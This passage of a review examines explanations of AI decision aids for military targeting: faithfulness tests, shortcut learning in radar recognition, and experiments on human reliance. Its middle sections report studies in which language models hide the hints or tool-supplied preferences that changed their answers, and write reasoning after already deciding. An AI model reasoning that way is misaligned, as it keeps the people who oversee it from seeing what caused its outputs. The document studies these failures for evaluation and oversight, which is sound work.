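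φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over every set of the other regions, |*S*| is the number of regions in it, and *v* is the score with only those regions visible. The calculation needs a score for every combination of regions, so three regions require 8 scores and twenty require more than a million.

To make a counterfactual, software searches for an input that is close to the real one but gets a different answer. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, note that nearly all such methods return a single example, such as a truck 6.4 metres long instead of 7.1. Newer methods return a range, such as any length under 6.5 metres, which gives a better idea of where the aid's answer changes. With images, the software also has to generate what the truck would look like without its canvas cover,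 and a poor edit can itself change the score. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same truck. If removing the mud would also have cleared it, a commander who saw only the counterfactual about the canvas would have an incomplete account of the score.

Many language models generate step-by-step text, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. It is the easiest explanation to get and to read, but the model generates it one word at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer.

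An internal trace is a record of the numbers inside the network as it processes one input. Engineers often train a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to test whether those numbers contain some piece of information, such as the presence of tyre ruts. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To learn whether it influenced the score, they have to change the numbers and run the network again.

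### Causes and justifications

An explanation can give the cause of an output, a justification for it, or both. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a case where the true cause is a poor justification. A classifier's two scores for a fishing boat, in fact a whaling ship, were too close to call. It gave 28% to "training ship", which the white paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat". Heat maps made with RISE showed that the military score came mainly from an object on the bow and the civilian score from the rigging. In the paper's scenario, an officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a harpoon for hunting whales and concludes that the boat is civilian. The map is useful because the officer knows what a harpoon looks like. The scenario is fictional, though, and its designers picked the photograph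 to make the point.

Conversely, a model can give a good argument that wasn't the cause of its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By that principle the car should have continued again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Many people would accept the principle as a reason, but it can't have produced both answers.

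To judge whether this truck is a lawful target, the commander needs a justification, and can check the one in the table by looking at the video for a canvas cover and a double axle, without knowing what caused the score. The commander does need to know the cause to judge whether the aid will be right about the next truck. If the score came mostly from the mud, the sensible argument about supply units doesn't make the aid any more reliable at the next farm.

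If a justification wasn't the cause of the output, its existence is also only weak evidence that the output is right. A language model that can write a fluent case for "military" could probably have written one for "farm truck" if the score had been lower. The commander should therefore count only the facts in the justification that someone can check.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

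A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the output. In an early and influential criticism, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows two heat maps of one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. They show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. Rudin also objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers never see that the map for a wrong label is just as convincing.

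The whaling ship's maps differed, so heat maps aren't always as uninformative as the husky's. But the officer could tell only because the display showed both. If the truck's map for "civilian" also covered the canvas and the axles, that would be a good reason to ignore its map for "military".

Rudin also argues more generally that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and users don't know where. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be the model itself. She prefers models simple enough to read directly, and says they are often just as accurate on well-organised tables of data. She grants that neural networks have a major advantage in analysing images, as the truck aid does, but thinks designers can make them partly readable too.

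Engineers can test a heat map by covering the area it marks and checking whether the network's score falls. But a truck with a blank square over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may change the score.

Written reasoning is easier to test, because an experimenter can plant a cause and then look for it in the text. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should include it. In the best-known version, run by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

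*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model changed its answer to the hinted one, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best, and larger models weren't reliably better. It was 79% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% when the hint was a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer.

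Young's rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's test and 75% in Young's. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement. The model may also have changed between the tests. Within Young's study, a second way of classifying the same cases gave an average of 83% instead of 70%.

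Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer. A rougher keyword count found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in its answers. A commander who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of what the test can detect.

In military work, a language model is more likely to be influenced by a retrieved report or an email than by a hint in a quiz question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) test a situation closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for advice on questions such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's political or ethical leanings. This information appeared either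 in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model had apparently called. It was either a plain summary or raw emails or browser history from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the preference came through a tool rather than in a message, and less often when the model had to infer it. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven models and widened it in four. This is a problem for a targeting platform. If retrieved emails show that headquarters already believes the farm is a depot, the model may lean towards that view, and its written reasoning is least likely to show this when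 the preference comes through a tool and has to be inferred.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored answer and one untailored answer, it would score the tailored one higher about 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by one or two percentage points when the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker model gained slightly more from the reasoning in all conditions.

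Mayne and colleagues have the best evidence in favor of explanations. They argue that tests with planted hints look only for failures, and that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from areas such as health and business, for example two patients who differed in at most two features. The model being tested diagnosed the first patient and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its diagnosis of the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. If the predictors were right 80% of the time without an explanation, closing 30% of the gap would bring them to 86%.

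A model's own explanation also helped predictors more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. The rate was around 7% for the most capable models, which their makers have since replaced.

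Both sets of results could be right, because explanations can be informative on average about a model's criteria and still leave out what decided a particular case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so testing it once can't settle whether its explanations are faithful.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, sort the possible failures by what went wrong, and each needs its own test:

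- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible case for it. Planted hints can detect this.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words themselves don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by damaging or removing steps of the text and checking whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. If so, replacing the text with a paraphrase should make the answers worse.

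Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and found that no company reports results for all three. OpenAI says that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. For those tasks, only an internal trace could show the cause of an answer. Researchers have started to use probes this way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work in which a probe showed that models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

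### Right answers for the wrong reason

The case for explanations is strongest when an aid does well in tests by relying on something that won't keep working, as the truck aid would if it had learned to look for mud. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, because the network uses whatever separates the categories most easily in its training examples.

For more than 25 years, researchers have compared vehicle recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, on flat grassland. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that a modern network trained on MSTAR identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of the test images. When the middle of every image was blanked out in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of grass, the network was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for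 guessing. With only the vehicle visible, it scored 98.5%. A network can therefore score highly from the vehicle alone, but it can also get most of that score without seeing the vehicle.

The ordinary test couldn't have revealed this, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network that had already learned from about 180,000 other radar images. Like the first network, it scored 99.1% on the full images. With the vehicles blanked out it scored 79.2%, so it could get more from the background than the first network could, a difference the standard score didn't show.

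A newer image collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle covers several scenes, so researchers can test the shortcut by changing the background. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on unseen images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on images from new scenes. Hiding the background raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%. The background therefore caused part of the drop, but most of the drop remained and must have had other causes.

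An explanation method can find such a shortcut without testing on new scenes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated Shapley values for the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background in eight networks that scored between 93% and 98% on MSTAR. The background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the best test score relied on the background most, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one most likely to fail somewhere else.

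This is good evidence that explanations can expose a fault that test scores miss, but it is less clear that they help a commander judge a single truck. Li and colleagues averaged over many images, and Shaya retrained the networks, which is work for developers, as Wood would expect. A commander on the MSTAR grassland who saw a heat map with half its colour on the grass would have learned that something was odd, but the network's answer would still have been right about 98 times in 100. The map becomes useful to a commander who also knows that the training images came from one kind of ground and that the present ground is different. If that commander sees colour over the farmyard mud, they should give the 80% much less weight. The truck may still be military, but the aid has provided less evidence of that than its score suggests.

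### When an explanation is no help

The commander has a few minutes to read an explanation. In Young's tests, the median length of a model's reasoning on one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That takes between two and a half and twelve minutes to read, at about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute. A summary is quicker to read, but the final answers in the same tests usually left out the hint. A heat map takes seconds, which is an advantage, although the commander also has to look at the heat map for the other label.

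Wood worries that people may think an aid is less likely to make mistakes simply because it comes with an explanation. This can happen even if the explanation is faithful and sensible. Suppose the heat map colours only the canvas and the double rear axle, not the mud. These are reasonable features for an army truck, and they did cause the score. But farmers also own trucks with canvas covers and double axles, and when the aid marks one of those by mistake, the heat map will look the same. Where only about one mark in twenty is right, as at the edge of the village, a sensible heat map shouldn't reassure anyone much.

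Explanations are also weakest where the commander most needs them, on things absent from the aid's training data. The whaling ship was a lucky case because the classifier's scores were low and close together, which prompted the officer to look. Shaya's last experiment shows what happens without that warning. The network trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two camera angles, 15° and 60°, and of 10 more types from 15° only. At 60° it recognised the 30 types 69% of the time, which might look acceptable to a user. It got the other 10 right only 9% of the time, and mislabelled nearly 90% of their images as one of the 30 types it had trained on from that angle.

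A heat map or a counterfactual for one of those errors would compare the strange vehicle with the types the network had learned. The map would probably mark the parts that most resemble the wrong type. A language model given the label would explain why the vehicle fits that label. None of this would show the commander that the network had no training examples of the vehicle's actual type.

The image's record would give a better warning because it includes the camera's angle. Shaya proposes that software compare this angle with that of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. On the 40 civilian types, accuracy averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The check takes almost no time and needs no access to the network, but it only works if the developers have told the armed forces which vehicles they photographed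 and from which angles.

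## Do people decide better when told an aid's limits or its reasons?

A warning about the camera's angle works only if the reader changes their decision at the right moments. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of question for more than 25 years. Older experiments used cockpit and combat aids. Recent ones mostly use short online tasks, and some compare confidence scores with explanations.

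### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, researchers pick a task with known answers, such as saying whether a blurred photograph shows a traffic light, and an aid that gets some cases wrong. They randomly assign participants to groups. One group works alone, another sees the aid's answers, and the rest see the answers with something extra, such as a confidence score, a warning about certain cases or an explanation. Researchers usually call a difference between groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

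Counting correct decisions can hide differences in the errors people make. Suppose the truck aid draws boxes around 100 trucks, of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian. One commander approves every box. A more careful commander rejects 10 of the civilian trucks, but also 10 of the military ones. Each makes 80 correct decisions, but the first has authorised strikes on 20 civilian trucks and the second on 10.

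Researchers therefore need two measures. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define *agreement* as how often people choose the aid's answer when it is right, and *recovery* as how often they reject its answer and find the right one when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share *a* of cases, agreement is *g* and recovery is *r*, the share of correct decisions is

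*ag* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The commander who approved everything has 100% agreement and 0% recovery, while the careful one has 87.5% and 50%. Appropriate reliance requires both numbers to be high. If an explanation only makes an aid more persuasive, agreement rises and recovery falls. Overall accuracy can then rise or fall depending on how often the aid is right, which researchers choose when they design an experiment.

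### Early experiments with cockpit and combat aids

A general warning that an aid can be wrong does little by itself. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were 100% reliable, and those with the computer that it was highly reliable but not infallible. The students with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed some of its advice even when the gauges contradicted it.

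Explaining why an aid makes mistakes has a stronger effect, though not always a good one. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the automated aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. The explanation helped them understand the system but didn't tell them how often to expect an error. They may have taken it as reassurance that the errors were under control.

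*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. A commander needs to consider which kinds of case an aid fails on as well as how often it fails, and this experiment gives little sign that people do so unprompted.

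Two other studies gave people information about reliability. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated a device that queries a target's transponder and reports "unknown" if no friendly reply comes back. An "unknown" target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed. The device's reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told half of the 24 participants its level. Those participants adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than the others did.

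In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls from icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is probably the closest of these experiments to a commander's situation, because professionals had to act on an uncertain warning with little time. The result favours giving information about each case over giving a single average, but the experiment didn't test whether giving reasons helps.

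### Telling people where an aid fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short warnings about the types of item an aid often gets wrong. They recruited 225 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. Each classified 30 items, which were hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or photographs of birds, depending on the task. The researchers fixed the aid's answers in advance so that it was right on 95% of ordinary items, but on only 40% and 20% of two groups of difficult ones. Some participants saw a note beside each difficult item, for instance that the model was 20% accurate for items of this type.

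On the reviews and the birds, people with the aid and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They also scored higher than people with the aid but no warnings, though with 25 people in each group this difference wasn't significant. On the satellite images nothing made a difference overall, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

The warnings helped most when people had to tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. People working alone did this fairly well. Those with the aid followed its mistakes and did significantly worse, but those who also saw the warning did not.

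People given the same kind of warning did no better than anyone else on the suspicious reviews it referred to. Unaided participants were right about 56% of the time on this task, barely better than guessing, so people who knew the aid was probably wrong still had no good answer of their own. In principle they could have reversed its advice, since a review is either genuine or fake and reversing an aid that is 20% accurate would be right 80% of the time. Knowing where an aid fails is useful to someone who has another way to find the answer, as the commander does if the drone can make another pass.

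The warnings also changed how people treated items without one. On the reviews, most of the gain came from people relying more on the aid for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. This was sensible in the experiment because the list of failure regions was complete. If testers have missed a region, a commander used to seeing warnings may take their absence as a sign that the aid is safe there.

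People can also be taught where an aid fails before they start using it. In the traffic-light experiment in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm compared people's past answers with the aid's and found groups of photographs where people relied on the aid too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. In training, participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the aid had been right, and then read the group's description and how often people and the aid were right in that group. They repeated any lesson they had answered wrongly.

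People working alone were right 78.5% of the time and the aid 79.0%. People who used the aid scored 77.2% without this training and 82.6% with it, a significant improvement. The trained group also took about two seconds less per photograph.

Everyone in the experiment, including the untrained group, had read a card listing the aid's accuracy under different conditions, which is a simple reliability envelope. According to the card, for instance, the aid was right 90% of the time when a photograph contained more than five traffic lights, 62% when it contained one to four, and 86% when it contained none. The untrained group still did no better with the aid than people without it. This may be partly because a person who doesn't yet know whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't tell which line of the card applies. Testers could make the same mistake with the truck aid by reporting its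 error rate for civilian trucks. A commander can see that a truck is under trees, but can't apply the civilian error rate without already knowing that the truck is civilian.

Practice with feedback seems to have made the information usable, which fits Wood's view that soldiers learn a system by training with it. The content of the practice also mattered. Another group practised on sets of photographs chosen by a different algorithm, without the descriptions, and didn't improve significantly. Trained people did no better when they were also shown, during the task, the advice about when to rely on the aid. The training also didn't help on a second task, multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5, where people scored 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations often already indicated uncertainty, and that the model was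 so much better than the participants that they had little to learn about overriding it.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked crowd workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw the aid's confidence as a frequency, such as being right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. They followed the aid more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should have. Workers who weren't shown its confidence followed it about equally often at every confidence level.

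Even so, the confidence scores didn't make the final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the aid were also hard for people, so they had no better answer to replace the aid's. In a follow-up, nine participants saw a bar chart, based on Shapley values, showing how much each fact about the person had contributed to the aid's answer. The chart had no detectable effect on when they followed the aid, but with so few participants the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

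Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger experiment, recruiting 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each condition. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations used aids that were far more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with the aid more often also made them more accurate. They therefore chose cases on which the aid and the participants were about equally accurate.

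Everyone who had the aid also saw its confidence, and some groups saw an explanation as well, either highlighted phrases or, for the LSAT, a short argument. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the aid and its confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. People alone were right 82% of the time, and the aid alone 84%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a member of the research team had written them. They often made people more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

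Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the aid's second-choice answer when its confidence in its first choice was low. People agreed with these first choices less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues used abstract visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel from eight options. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the aid's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after the aid's answer and 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of one to five, hardly changed when they saw the aid's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. Not every study finds this rise. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people with an aid were slightly more confident than people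 without one, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference to their confidence.

Cohen and colleagues then gave 100 other students ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. The aid was wrong on four of the ten. Students who read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84% of the aid's right answers and recovered from 16% of its wrong ones. Students who saw a probability for each option agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%. That is 13 recoveries against 30, out of 80 chances in each group.

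That is a large gap, and it favors reliability information. But the differences in recovery among the four groups that had an aid fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055), and their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either. The probabilities also came from a different model, a network trained on this type of puzzle, so the two groups saw different mistakes, and the network's may have been easier to notice. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment with one model, but it is weak evidence for choosing a display.

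### When an explanation can be checked

Cohen and colleagues got the opposite result with LSAT questions. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, and ChatGPT-5's advice was wrong on four.

| What the students saw with the LSAT advice | Agreement when it was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
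| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with it more often and also recovered from its mistakes more often. They were the only group to score above the 60% they would have earned by always following its advice. The probabilities helped little, partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Even with the explanations, students missed more than half of its mistakes.

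An LSAT question asks people to judge an argument, and the explanation is also an argument in words. A student can follow it step by step, and finding a flaw in it tells them something about the answer. The puzzles are visual, so a student has to translate the words back into shapes before checking anything. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the difference between the LSAT and puzzle results, alongside the different models and probabilities. It can't fully explain the difference, because Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from expert explanations on the LSAT, and those explanations also did worse than ChatGPT-5's in Cohen and colleagues' study. University students may also read explanations more carefully than crowd workers do.

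Other experiments support the idea that checking is what matters. Law and colleagues tested their links between a chatbot's figures and the steps behind them in two experiments with 90 participants each. When every claim was correct, people with the links rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. When some claims contained planted errors, people with the links rated the wrong ones as less accurate than people with no explanation or only the program code did. Both changes are in the right direction, which is unusual in this field. But participants only had to rate claims, not act on them, and the links lead to arithmetic, which is much easier to check than the ownership of a truck.

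A written explanation can discourage people from checking the evidence behind an AI system's answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which non-experts saw an AI system's verdicts on claims and could open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence consistently, but opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, going back to it if the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable each source was, though the experiment deliberately hid the sources' identities. So people seem to look for where evidence comes from without being prompted.

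Röber and colleagues found that the form of an explanation matters too. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help. People who saw counterfactuals as ranges made better estimates than people with no explanation, and later let the model make the estimate more often. Single counterfactuals and scores for each feature had no significant effect. The ranges didn't make people better at predicting the model's output. The extra reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of a house's ten features. People who relied on the model tended to make smaller errors in this study, so the extra reliance was useful, but the results don't show that people could have caught a bad estimate.

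The commander can confirm the aid's explanation, that the truck has a canvas cover and a double axle, within seconds, but farm trucks have them too, so this hardly tests the conclusion that the truck is military. A link to yesterday's radio report would be more useful if the report names the unit the truck belongs to, because the commander could then ask whether that unit is really in the village.

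### Advice in separate parts

Giving people more of the evidence doesn't always lead them to check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each car from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Some participants saw only the combined judgment, and others saw all three. Half of each group also read explanations.

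Seeing that the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications differed didn't change people's decisions, though the researchers had hoped it would make them more careful. When people saw that the verdicts matched, they followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two matched. Participants couldn't have known this, and outside the experiment two matching assessments often are better evidence than one. But on a targeting platform the two may share a source, and then a match is weak evidence that they are right.

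With the separate verdicts, people followed right advice more often (75% of the time instead of 70%) but overrode wrong advice less often (36% instead of 42%). Their overall accuracy rose by about two points, which wasn't significant. Explanations raised accuracy by a significant three points or so. With them, people followed right advice 75% of the time instead of 70%, and overrode wrong advice about as often as before (38% instead of 40%). Mishra and colleagues conclude that neither addition helped people tell right advice from wrong.

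The small gains in accuracy also depended on the aid being usually right. People who saw only the combined verdict followed right advice 68% of the time and overrode wrong advice 44% of the time, so they decided correctly on 62% of the cars. People who saw separate verdicts and explanations followed right advice 77% of the time and overrode wrong advice 35% of the time, so they decided correctly on about 67%. If both groups had behaved the same with a worse aid, the fuller display would have helped only when the aid was right more than about 47% of the time. At the edge of the village, where one mark in twenty is right, it would have cut correct decisions from 45% to about 38%. People would probably become more sceptical of such an aid if they found out afterwards how often it was wrong, but a commander may never learn who was in the truck.

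Even the best group scored below the 75% that a person would have got by always following the aid. Participants overrode the advice in about 30% of cases, and the advice was right in more than two thirds of those. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern: on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They also cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which found that AI advice improves people's performance but that adding explanations brings no further improvement on average.

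That average fits the results of Bansal and colleagues and the visual puzzles. It fits the LSAT experiment with ChatGPT-5 and the house prices less well, and the used cars fall in between. The most consistent finding is that explanations make people agree with an aid more. Explanations improve recovery much less often, and the clearest example comes from a task where people could test the argument themselves. There is less evidence on failure regions, but it includes a clear gain after training and several cases where a warning made no difference.

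### Who took part

None of these experiments gave officers a targeting aid. Most participants were crowd workers or students who spent a few seconds on a photograph or about a minute on an LSAT question, and a mistake cost them a small payment at most. A commander has more at stake and might check more carefully, but might also be tired, under fire or answering to a superior who wants a decision. The pilots in the icing experiment were professionals, but they weren't choosing targets.

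Experience with a task doesn't guarantee better use of an aid. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. The tutors rejected more of the wrong advice than the crowd workers did, but they also rejected more of the right advice and were less accurate overall, at 71% against 75%. Written reasoning made both groups more likely to accept wrong advice, while highlighted phrases had no significant effect on this. The reasoning also increased the tutors' average time per case from about 6 seconds to 10 without a significant gain in accuracy. Officers might resemble these tutors, but most of the tutors were in their early twenties, and their experience is hard to compare with a military career.

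Few of the studies directly compare reliability information with reasons. Zhang and colleagues had only nine people in their explanation group, and Cohen and colleagues had 20 in each of theirs. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone with the aid a confidence score, so they tested what explanations add to the score, not whether explanations or scores work better alone. None of them compared a list of the kinds of cases where an aid fails with explanations of the same aid's outputs, which is the choice an army faces if it can provide only one.

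An experiment that did this would need officers, realistic drone images, and four groups: one given the failure regions, one the explanations, one both, and one neither. It should let participants ask for another look, since a commander often can, and should use a realistic share of wrong marks. Some of those wrong marks should come from conditions missing from the list of failure regions, because defenders of explanations expect a list to miss such errors.

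## Can a known error rate settle a particular case?

An error rate describes a group of outputs, but a commander has to decide about one truck, and that truck belongs to many groups whose error rates may differ. Researchers can therefore test whether officers use an aid's error rates sensibly only if they know which rate the officers should have used.

Suppose analysts have checked 1,000 vehicles that the aid marked as military and found that 50 were civilian, an error rate of 5%. On open ground 19 of 950 marks were wrong, or 2%, while in towns 31 of 50 were wrong, or 62%. Because these rates are shares of the vehicles marked, they already reflect how common military vehicles are in each place. The aid has now marked a truck in a town, near a market, at dusk. The analysts can group their records in several ways that would cover this truck.

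| Group of marked vehicles | Wrong marks | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 4–7% |
| In towns | 31 of 50 | 62% | 47–75% |
| At dusk | 8 of 80 | 10% | 4–19% |
| In towns, near markets | 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% |
| In towns, at dusk | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1–81% |
| In towns, near markets, at dusk | no cases | unknown | unknown |

Every row is an accurate count, and the truck belongs in all of them. The English logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate a probability for a new case, and a different group can give a different probability.

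One common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. Marks in towns are a subset of all marks, so 62% replaces the overall figure of 5%, which would have badly misled a commander who knew nothing else. But the rule can't choose between marks in towns and marks at dusk, because neither group contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025) define the reference class problem as this situation in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. The rule also doesn't settle whether 12 marks near markets are enough data to be reliable.

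Roth and Tolbert repeat a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. In this version, the numbers are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is. If 11 people had paid, the three percentages would barely change, but nobody could tell whether Alfred had paid.

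Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects more than the frequency account of probability. The other main accounts face it too, he argues, unless they are too vague to guide anyone's decisions. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once people stop looking for the one true probability of an event, because a probability is always a probability given something. The truck has a 62% chance of being civilian given that it is in a town, and a 10% chance given that it is dusk. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability a person should act on. Calling the number a degree of confidence doesn't help either, because, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out, a person would still have to work out which facts ought to determine that confidence.

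### How far finer envelopes can go

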